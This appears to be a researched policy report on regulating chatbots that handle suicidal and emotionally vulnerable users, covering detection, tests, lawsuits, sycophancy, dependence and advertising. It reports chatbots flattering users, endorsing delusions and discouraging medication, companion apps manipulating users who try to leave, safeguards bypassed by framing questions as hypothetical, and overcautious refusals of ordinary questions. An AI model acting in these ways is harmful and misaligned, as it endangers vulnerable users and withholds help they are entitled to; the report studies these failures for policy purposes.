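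Warning signs can also be spread across separate conversations, and a chatbot that starts each one afresh will miss the connection. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier warning signs written by a specially trained model. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score means some notes may contain mistakes, and a mistaken note about suicide could lead ChatGPT to treat a harmless question in a later conversation as a warning sign.

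### A classifier or the chatbot's own judgement

A company can detect danger with a classifier, a separate program that scores text by how likely it is to indicate risk. The company chooses a threshold, and any score above it triggers an action, such as showing a hotline number. Lowering the threshold catches more suicidal users but also raises more false alarms. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT had sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing".

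Alternatively, the company can train the chatbot itself to detect danger as it writes a reply. A large language model can handle irony, song lyrics and sudden changes of mood better than a simple classifier, and it can ask a question when the meaning is unclear. But this method produces no score for a regulator to check, and a user who persuades the model to comply also disables the safeguard. In one experiment described by Zuromski and colleagues, researchers first stated clearly that they were at high risk, then described their next questions as hypothetical or academic. Most of the models soon gave them the information they had first asked for.

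Combining a simple detector with a slower reasoning model is better than using either alone. The detector takes little computing power, so it can scan every conversation and pass only the few worrying ones to the reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models.

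### The reply and the hotline

When a young person tells a clinician about suicidal thoughts, the clinician tries to find out how immediate the danger is, gives crisis contacts, encourages the patient to involve a parent or another trusted adult, and sends the patient to emergency services if the risk is high. Researchers check chatbot replies for much the same steps.

Common Sense Media and OpenAI differ on whether a chatbot should keep talking to a user after referring them to help. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), an assessment by Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents on media, recommends that the chatbot give crisis contacts, urge the teenager to find a trusted adult, and then end the conversation or redirect it firmly. It criticises even an offer to stay with the user while they work out whom to contact. OpenAI has published a model reply to a user with frightening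 delusions that suggests 988 and a doctor, then says, "Let's keep talking."

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, treat presenting the chatbot as adequate crisis care and breaking off abruptly without a safe alternative as major safety errors. That seems right, because if someone has only a chatbot to tell that they want to die, and it ends the conversation, they have little reason to admit it again. A chatbot can reasonably continue the conversation until a human takes over, provided that it keeps working towards that handover.

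In the United States, chatbots usually refer suicidal users to 988, the national Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which people can call or text at any hour. Nobody outside the chatbot companies knows how many users follow the referral, because the companies have not published their data. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported contacting a crisis line after the chatbot suggested it, and some found the suggestion distressing. People whom the referral helped may have been less likely to be interviewed. In a separate test of 29 chatbots, most offered emergency contacts but often got the details wrong.

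A "warm handoff" would leave the user with less to do, because the chatbot would connect them directly to a counsellor instead of displaying a phone number. Some platforms already let users contact a hotline from the chat window, but researchers have yet to test whether more people get help as a result. It is unclear whether the AMA is calling for warm handoffs. Medical Economics writes that chatbots would have to "hand users off to appropriate resources", while Henry writes of referrals, which could include displaying a phone number.

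### Telling a friend, a parent or the police

OpenAI has gone beyond referral by notifying people close to the user. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar feature for adults, introduced in May 2026. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If the automated system later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a brief message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and that they should check in. The message doesn't quote the chat.

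ChatGPT's trusted contact feature is carefully designed and respects the user's choice, but it helps only those who planned ahead. Someone who first opens ChatGPT during a crisis won't have nominated a contact, and people with nobody to nominate are among those at greatest risk. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) adds that a person in crisis may struggle to set the feature up.

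Calling the police is a much bigger step. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, to respect users' privacy. The next month it made an exception for minors in imminent danger whose parents it could not reach. In the summaries of its letters, the AMA does not ask for companies to contact parents or the police. Whether Congress should require such contact depends heavily on how often the detector is wrong.

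### A million users in one week

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR still used this estimate in September 2026, when it put the number at more than a million people a week, so OpenAI has probably not published a newer one.

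If a chatbot has 1,000,000 weekly users and 1,500 of them show such signs, a detector with 95% sensitivity will flag 95% of those 1,500, or 1,425 users, and miss 75. If the detector also has 99% specificity, it will correctly leave 99% of the other 998,500 users unflagged but wrongly flag the remaining 1%, or 9,985 people. Only about 12% of the 11,410 flagged users will actually show signs.

The detector isn't bad. It is looking for something rare, so even a small error rate among the many swamps the correct results among the few. Making it more specific helps enormously:

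| Specificity | Users at risk found | Other users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1,425 | about 1,000 | 59% |
| 99.99% | 1,425 | about 100 | 93% |

The rates in the table are illustrative. Zuromski and colleagues found almost no research on how well the detectors in consumer chatbots work in real time. Detection is also harder in practice than the table suggests, because real detectors typically check individual messages and each person sends many. If a user sends 50 messages a week and errors are independent, a detector needs a specificity of about 99.98% per message to keep 99% of unaffected users free of false alarms that week.

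The 0.15% figure comes from an imperfect detector. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. If the detector wrongly counted one user in 2,000, a third of the 0.15% would be mistakes. The figure also leaves out people who only hinted that they were suicidal, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

At 99% specificity, the chatbot flags seven people wrongly for every one it flags correctly. An automatic response is worth making if it helps the person flagged correctly at least seven times as much as it harms each person flagged wrongly. A hotline notice probably passes that test easily, because most people flagged wrongly will ignore it or feel mildly annoyed, while it may save the life of the person flagged correctly. A company can reasonably set a low threshold for showing the hotline number and accept thousands of unnecessary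 notices.

A law requiring chatbots to call the police automatically would do a great deal of harm for each person it reached in time. Officers would go to seven homes where nobody had shown signs of planning suicide, and an unexpected visit can frighten, humiliate or occasionally injure the person it is meant to protect. Even at 99.9% specificity, about four visits in ten would be mistakes. A correct flag means only that someone showed signs of planning or intent, not that they're about to act, and most people who think about suicide never attempt it.

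Human review makes stronger action more defensible. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and dismiss 95% of the false ones. About 1,280 correct flags and 500 false ones remain, so the share of correct flags rises from 12% to 72%, but the system misses about 140 more people at risk. That accuracy may be good enough for sending a discreet message to a friend the user chose. It still seems too low for calling the police, unless the conversation shows an emergency already under way.

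At ten minutes a case, though, reviewing 11,410 flags would take nearly 50 full-time reviewers for every million users, and a service with ChatGPT's audience would need more than 30,000. OpenAI's "small team" can presumably cope because few users have enrolled and because its threshold for a serious concern is much higher than in this example.

### How chatbots respond in tests

A team at RAND led by McBain wrote 30 questions about suicide and had clinicians rate how dangerous a direct answer to each would be. The team then put every question to three chatbots 100 times. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* lists the models as ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the questions in the lowest risk category, and all three chatbots declined to answer those in the highest.

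Between those extremes, the chatbots were "all over the map", McBain said in RAND's podcast *Youth Are Using Chatbots as Therapists. What Are the Risks?* (2026). When asked one question that clinicians considered high-risk, ChatGPT answered directly almost every time and Claude about half the time. Gemini refused nearly anything that contained the word "suicide", including requests for statistics. Some of the most dangerous questions produced only an error message, which reveals nothing harmful but is a terrible response to someone who may be about to die. McBain thinks newer models may produce these errors less often.

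RAND's other study, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, tested whether chatbots can recognise a good reply. The models rated possible responses to 24 hypothetical disclosures, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of experts on suicide. Lower scores mean closer agreement with the experts. According to another review, *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7, better than trained mental health professionals. ChatGPT-4o scored 45.7, about level with counsellors who hold a master's degree, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.5, similar to untrained school staff. All three rated replies too highly, especially those that sounded warm but that the experts considered inappropriate. A chatbot with the same bias might comfort a suicidal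 user without asking whether they are safe.

Those models are now old. In November 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab published tests of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI (running Llama 4). Testers posed as teenagers, using teen accounts where the company offered them, and covered 13 mental health conditions in single messages and long conversations. All four chatbots had improved significantly at handling explicit statements about suicide and self-harm. They generally expressed concern, gave crisis contacts and encouraged the teenager to tell an adult.

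The chatbots did much worse when testers revealed the same kind of information gradually. When a tester told ChatGPT directly about self-harm, it provided the 988 crisis line, a text line and advice to confide in an adult. In a longer conversation, a tester hinted at self-harm and asked how to hide the scars from the swim team, and ChatGPT recommended pharmacy products. Claude was better than the others at connecting scattered signs and was harder to distract, but the assessment still rated the whole category an unacceptable risk for teenagers.

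The assessment's explanation is that chatbots treat each message "somewhat independently". That is doubtful, since the model receives the earlier messages along with the new one. Training is a likelier cause. If developers trained the models mostly on short, explicit examples, the models would learn to respond to certain phrases and not to a pattern that builds over 40 messages. In that case, more training on long conversations should help.

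OpenAI's figures suggest that its newer models respond better to suicidal users, although the company ran the evaluation itself. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI scored its October 2025 version of GPT-5 at 91% compliance with the behaviour it wanted, against 77% for the August version. Clinicians who compared replies found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the October version than from the older GPT-4o. But those clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about which replies were acceptable, so the 91% score shows high compliance with OpenAI's own standard rather than one that experts agree on.

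In May 2026 OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. When the warning signs were spread across separate conversations, the improvement was 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. Such percentages are hard to interpret without the starting point, because a 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%.

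Liu and colleagues independently tested more recent models between 20 July and 5 August 2026: ChatGPT with GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. They wrote eight fictional conversations in which the user moves from vague distress to acute danger over five messages. Three experts decided in advance by which message the chatbot had to recommend adequate real-world help. The researchers presented each conversation in three ways: one message at a time with no history, as an ordinary conversation, and as a single prompt that gathered the user's messages so far and told the model to consider them all.

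The chatbots recommended the right help in time in 21 of 24 cases when given the gathered prompt, but in only 12 of 24 in ordinary conversations, hardly better than the 10 of 24 with no history at all. They treated the situation as less urgent than the experts did in a third of their replies to the later messages of ordinary conversations. The models could evidently recognise the danger, but often failed to do so in ordinary conversations, which is how people actually use them.

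The companies differed widely around this average. The published results imply that in ordinary conversations ChatGPT acted in time in at least six of the eight cases, Gemini in three to five, and Doubao in one at most. ChatGPT did slightly better in ordinary conversations than with the gathered prompt, so it may have largely overcome the old weakness in longer exchanges, at least over five messages. Eight scripts are too few for a firm ranking, and Doubao may do better in Chinese than in English, the language of the test. Still, if one company can do this, asking chatbots to do it "reliably" is more realistic than it was in 2025, and the companies that lag behind have less excuse.

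Companion chatbots probably do worse than general-purpose ones. Zuromski and colleagues report that they offer fewer referrals and rarely mention crisis services unless the user asks. In one study, researchers posed as a teenage girl who wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity", and 30% of the chatbots supported the idea. Role-play may contribute, since a companion that stays in character will treat such a statement as part of the story.

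### The lawsuits over deaths

Two lawsuits have shaped the debate in Congress more than any of these tests. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in federal court in Florida in October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that the company's chatbots had drawn him into an intense emotional relationship and had failed to get him help when he wrote about killing himself. The company denied liability and argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined at that stage to treat the output as protected speech. In January 2026 the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided what caused her son's death.

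The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. They filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco Superior Court, according to FOX 29's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions*. They alleged that ChatGPT had "coached" their son in planning and carrying out his suicide, in the words of the Associated Press (2025), and that nobody had intervened even though OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused his death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use by getting around safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

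Both numbers come from the parties' filings, not from a court's findings. If both are accurate, the detector worked and the chatbot showed the boy referrals, but he still died. A company could then satisfy much of the AMA's crisis rule without protecting someone in his position. The rule would need to cover what the chatbot does after a user ignores one referral or many, and what else it writes between referrals.

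Zuromski and colleagues present the two deaths as demonstrating the harm that chatbots can do to suicidal young people. The cases are good reasons to investigate, but they can't establish how common such harm is. Lawyers and journalists find the worst cases, and a chatbot persuading someone to call a friend doesn't lead to a lawsuit. In a survey cited in the same review, 3% of students who used an AI companion said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. That is also weak evidence, because people can't know what they would otherwise have done.

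Coincidence also accounts for some deaths among chatbot users. Nearly 50,000 people die by suicide in the United States each year, and Pew found that 44% of adults use ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had no effect on suicide and its users died by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, they would still account for roughly 20,000 of these deaths each year. Many would have told it how they felt. A transcript can prove that a chatbot gave a terrible reply, but not that a better reply would have saved the person.

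To estimate the effect, researchers would have to follow many people at risk over time, recording their chatbot use, their suicidal thoughts and the other help they received. Zuromski and colleagues found no such study of young people. They suggest giving adolescents short surveys several times a day after a hospital stay, and asking permission to read their chatbot conversations. A jury can decide whether a company was negligent towards one user without knowing the national effect.

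### Privacy, silence and the shortage of care

Detecting suicidal users on this scale requires software to examine very private messages, and sometimes a stranger reads them too. Trusted Contact is voluntary, but a federally mandated system might not be. Even if no human reads the messages, detection creates a record that the user was flagged as suicidal, which a hacker could steal or a court could order the company to produce.

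Some people will respond by confiding less. Stigma, fear of hospital and, among teenagers, fear that their parents will find out already keep people from seeking human help, and may be why some prefer a chatbot. If a third of the 1,500 users in the example stopped revealing suicidal thoughts after hearing that the chatbot might call the police, even a perfect detector would find only 1,000 people, fewer than the imperfect one did before. The other 500 might say nothing, or move to a chatbot with no safeguards. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring companies to tell users in advance who might learn of a conversation and when.

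Excessive caution also makes a chatbot's replies less useful. Someone who asks how to support a suicidal brother, for example, needs advice as well as a phone number. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which only 4% of responses to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention advice, perhaps because developers had trained the models to avoid the subject. A strict penalty, like the ban on diagnosis, would push companies to make their chatbots avoid it even more.

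The last objection is that a referral helps only as much as the care it leads to. A hotline counsellor can help someone through a crisis, but many callers will still have no therapist afterwards. Studies of text-based crisis services have found that they reduce distress in the short term, but there isn't enough evidence to show that they reduce suicidal thoughts or attempts. Giving the number is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and may save a life. The objection is a better argument for requiring companies to publish how many users they refer and, with the crisis lines' help, how many of those users reach a person.

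## Emotional dependence and excessive agreement

A crisis rule would affect a small share of conversations, but Whyte's call for chatbots that reduce emotional dependence could change how they respond to anyone who is lonely or upset. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that harms the user or displaces other people. Someone can talk to a chatbot every night without being dependent on it, but a person who stops answering friends because the chatbot is easier company is probably dependent.

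### Why people might come to depend on a chatbot

Dependence could begin with the same training on people's preferences that encourages sycophancy. If a man writes that he shouted at his sister, one reply might tell him his anger makes sense, while another might ask how she took it. If people choose the soothing reply even slightly more often, training will push the chatbot towards soothing replies in millions of similar conversations, whether or not anyone at the company wants it to flatter users.

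Memory and a persona make the exchange feel personal. A companion chatbot with a name and a face may ask how a user's job interview went on Tuesday. Unlike a friend, it replies at any hour and needs nothing in return.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep people talking. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, as De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) point out in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper. The incentive is strongest for apps that show advertisements. A company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing power used in every extra hour of chat, so it wants users to renew but not necessarily to chat for longer.

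A good therapist sometimes withholds the comfort a patient asks for. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may repeatedly ask whether a door handle has contaminated her. Reassurance relieves her for a few minutes and teaches her to ask again, so a therapist would normally help her to tolerate the doubt. Therapy also has goals, and it succeeds when the patient no longer needs it. Therapists do earn money from patients who stay, and some patients become dependent on them, but professional rules discourage therapists from prolonging treatment unnecessarily, and so do long waiting lists, which chatbot companies don't have.

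### How agreement affects people's judgement

The best evidence on sycophancy comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026), which measured how often 11 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

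The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", appears to be a difference in percentage points, because a ratio cannot be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human figure is zero. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, humans endorsed the person's action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, which is more than twice as often.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to either approve or disapprove of their behaviour. After eight exchanges, those with the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other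 person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50% after approval.

Participants also rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to come back for similar advice. Those who were told that a reply came from an AI trusted it less, but it swayed their judgement just as much. This is another reason to doubt that reminding people they are talking to a machine protects them.

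The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people contrite. Although the paper's title refers to dependence, Cheng and colleagues measured participants' stated wish to return after a single conversation. They did not study whether flattery makes depression or anxiety worse, and apparently no one else had either. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covered 119 articles and found no research on how sycophancy affects users' symptoms.

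### Companions that resist a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They used GPT-4o to write the user's side of 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user said goodbye, and two people classified the app's reply. Five of the apps responded with some form of emotional manipulation in an average of 37.4% of conversations. The rate was 13.5% on Chai, 26.5% on Character.AI, 31% on Replika and 59% on PolyBuzz, the highest of the five. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did so.

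To see whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten more minutes. The chatbot's reply to the goodbye depended on the group to which the researchers had randomly assigned them:

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
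| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints at one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The tactics clearly work, but they kept people on the app for only another minute or so. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained many of the extra messages in other groups; people did not stay out of enjoyment. Of those who kept writing, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it. In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, so the tactics may not be good for business.

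It is less clear that companies designed these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a language model trained on romantic fiction may write clingy goodbyes without being told to. Whether the replies were designed matters less to a regulator, because the company can use the same test to find them and train the model to stop.

### Short-term relief and longer-term dependence

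Companion chatbots can also make people feel better. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by De Freitas and three colleagues, reports five studies in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. In one experiment, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another study, participants (314 people, according to the working paper on farewells) talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day. They felt less lonely after each conversation throughout the week. Feeling heard explained much of the benefit.

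*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which daily texting with a human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, even though the peer was a randomly assigned stranger. However, the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

In the largest of the longer experiments, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly overall. No group went without a chatbot, so the season or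 the holidays could explain both changes.

In the study's best-known finding, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk, so this is a correlation, even though the trial was randomised. The chatbot may have made heavy users lonelier, or people who were having a bad month may have talked to it more. News of the trial can easily make the finding sound causal.

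The differences between the randomly assigned groups were tiny. People with the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower than text users on a five-point scale of dependence. Those given personal topics scored 0.06 points lower on dependence than those with a free choice, but 0.03 points higher on a four-point scale of loneliness. These figures are less reliable than they look because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for time spent talking, which the assigned voice itself affected. The trial also had little chance of detecting severe dependence, since average use was only 5.3 minutes a day and most participants had never used a companion chatbot.

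Relief and dependence can both be real because they occur on different timescales. Suppose a widower rates his loneliness at 6 out of 10 before each evening's conversation and 4 afterwards. Over a year he stops going to his chess club, and the ratings rise gradually to 7 before and 5 after. A researcher who measured him every evening would be right to conclude that the chatbot helped, as would one who compared January with December and concluded that he had become lonelier. The nightly relief might even have made him lonelier over the year by making it easier to stay at home. The conversations might instead have given him the confidence to go back to the club. Neither study lasted long enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

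Most other research on dependence cannot do so either. Of the 36 articles Diel and colleagues reviewed, 19 were correlational. One study that followed people over time found that poor mental health predicted later problematic chatbot use, but not the reverse. The questionnaires are also weak because researchers often adapt them from work on smartphone or internet addiction and have not checked them against clinical assessments. One survey classed 76% of chatbot users as mildly to moderately dependent, which suggests the questionnaire is too broad. The reviewers also warn against treating every bond with a chatbot as an illness, because some users find these bonds helpful.

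### The audit of 810 conversations

Unlike surveys and trials, which follow people, an audit can test the chatbots directly. *Nature Medicine* published a large audit on 7 August 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. The February preprint, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), describes the method.

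The researchers created 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and a strong fear of abandonment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement, permission for something risky, or closeness. One profile was a lonely, depressed person who gradually tries to make the chatbot their main emotional support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user three times with each of nine models, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges.

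Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then scored each exchange and each whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 39 kinds of behaviour. The analysis used the 13 most relevant to mental health, including encouraging dependence, going along with delusions and feeding a cycle of reassurance. The tested models were Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, and Llama 3.1 70B.

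Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved best and Grok 4 worst. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok. Concerning behaviour was most common with users who had symptoms of psychosis or mania, and with those who wanted closeness or admiration for an extreme state of mind. It usually built up over several exchanges. For example, a user who fears abandonment might ask whether the chatbot really cares, get a declaration of devotion, and soon need another. Each reply sounds kind, so a test that scores single replies would miss the pattern. According to the University of Oxford, when the researchers replaced one concerning reply early in a conversation, the later exchanges became safer.

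The results may be biased towards Claude, which performed best, because Claude also simulated the users and scored the conversations. The auditing software, Petri, also comes from Claude's developer, Anthropic. Weilnhammer and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rescore the conversations, and its scores agreed closely with Claude's (correlation 0.9), which makes bias in the scoring unlikely. This check does not rule out that Claude responds better to users simulated by Claude.

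The simulated users also pushed hard for bad replies, so the university warns against using the results to estimate how often such replies occur in ordinary use. The audit shows that chatbots produced replies that psychiatrists have reason to fear, but it could not measure how many real people such replies harm, because simulated users have no mental health that could worsen.

### Delusions after long chatbot use

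*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on a real patient's chat transcript. The patient, a British man in his 30s with no psychiatric history, took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event. Over the next week he slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length to GPT-4o about a spiritual awakening. The chatbot gave him some sensible advice, such as not to leave his job without a plan, but it also wrote, "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next." It discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic doctors had prescribed, and he refused it.

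Doctors detained him in hospital, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". He recovered, and later wrote that he had become attached to a conversation that never ended because "the computer can always reply". Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness, but their transcript shows that the chatbot encouraged his delusions while he was manic and advised him against treatment.

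To find out how common such cases are, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026 (*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, 2026). They found 28 patients (0.013%) with a psychotic disorder whose notes described chatbot use that made their symptoms worse. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these cases, and to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

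The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could find a case only if a clinician had asked about chatbots and written down the answer. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure is five times as high as the one from Bergson and colleagues, and it counts people whether or not ChatGPT had anything to do with their symptoms, so the two figures don't really "converge", despite what the researchers write.

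Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattery. Slightly more than half of the study period fell after that release, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases there. The excess is consistent with a sycophantic model doing more harm, but also with growth in chatbot use and with clinicians learning to ask about it.

"AI psychosis" is a label for cases like these and not a diagnosis, because nobody has established agreed criteria that separate it from other conditions. The Vanderbilt patients had ordinary diagnoses such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, call the idea "a working construct rather than a validated clinical entity". Another review, *Characterizing the spiral*, concludes that no reported case has shown that a chatbot caused a delusion.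 Most published accounts include no structured psychiatric assessment, so it is often unclear whether the person was already ill.

Theories about how chatbots might contribute to delusions have little data behind them. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a vulnerable user, a flattering chatbot and its invented facts combine to produce delusional thinking. That is plausible, and the British transcript fits it well. But Diel and colleagues found seven articles on the subject, of which six were conceptual and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users. Congress does not need to settle the question of cause before requiring companies to stop their chatbots from endorsing delusions or talking patients out of their medication.

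### What a law could require

Whyte did not specify how a company would show that its chatbot reduces dependence. Three kinds of rule seem possible, and some would be much easier for a regulator to enforce than others.

**Break reminders** are the easiest to enforce, because an inspector with a test account can see whether one appears. In late 2024, Character.AI introduced a notice that appears after an hour's use, and OpenAI added reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. But the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 28 minutes a day, and would probably never have seen a reminder set for one hour, let alone for the three hours in New York's law. A reminder could instead appear after a pattern of use, such as conversations after midnight on most nights. The kind of randomised trial that could test reminders about talking to a machine could also test this one, if researchers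 recorded how people slept.

Congress could start with **limits on simulated affection** that forbid a chatbot to plead, threaten or claim to suffer when a user wants to leave. A regulator could repeat the farewell test with a few hundred conversations per app. The two people who classified the replies in the original study almost always agreed, so the standard is clear enough to enforce. Flourish's result was zero in 200, so its true rate is probably below 1.5%, by the rule of thumb for tests with no failures. Other companies could reasonably be held to a similar limit.

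The evidence for restricting warmth in general is much weaker. The expressive voice in the ChatGPT trial did not increase dependence, and in one of the *Science* experiments a friendly tone made no difference to how far flattery swayed people. Adults may also want a chatbot that plays a loving partner, although the case for limits is stronger with children. A sudden change can also do harm. In a study of 58 users of the companion app Soulmate, included in the review by Diel and colleagues, some compared the app's shutdown to the death of a loved one. Existing users should therefore get notice before any limit on affection takes effect.

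**Published sycophancy tests** would address the cause most directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators require audits before release, using measures like theirs. A test that measured only agreement would be easy to game, because a chatbot that condemned everyone would get a perfect score. A better test would describe the same quarrel twice, once from each person's side, and count how often the chatbot told both people they were right. The tester would not have to decide who was right or rely on Reddit users' votes to do so. An outside body would need to keep the test cases secret.

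Developers already run tests of this kind, but they choose the measure and the pass mark. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. It reported that its latest version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of difficult conversations of this type, compared with 50% for the previous version. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Without a shared definition of attachment, nobody can compare that figure with another company's, or tell whether a later fall means that fewer users are attached or that the company narrowed its definition. A law could set the definition and require developers to report the figure every year.

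## Advertising and the privacy of conversations

Advertising rewards companies for long conversations and gives them a commercial use for what people write in them. Henry reports that the AMA wants Congress to "strongly discourage" advertising in chatbots that offer mental health support and to prohibit it in chatbots that talk to minors. Companies would have to label any remaining advertisements clearly and keep sponsors from influencing advice about care, and they could not share user information with outside advertisers or trackers.

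The American Medical Association (AMA) uses the phrase "discourage or prohibit" in its press release, so it may not have settled on a position on advertising to adults. Legislatures usually ban a practice, tax it or leave it alone, so a law that only discouraged advertising would be unusual. A ban would carry more legal risk, because a court would ask whether it restricted truthful advertising more than necessary. The case for a ban is stronger with children, which may be why the AMA takes a firmer position on advertising to them.

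### Advertisements beside answers and inside them

If a woman tells a chatbot that she has slept badly for six weeks, the company could show her the same mattress advertisement it shows everyone else. The advertisement would use nothing she wrote, and a clear label would address most of the risk.

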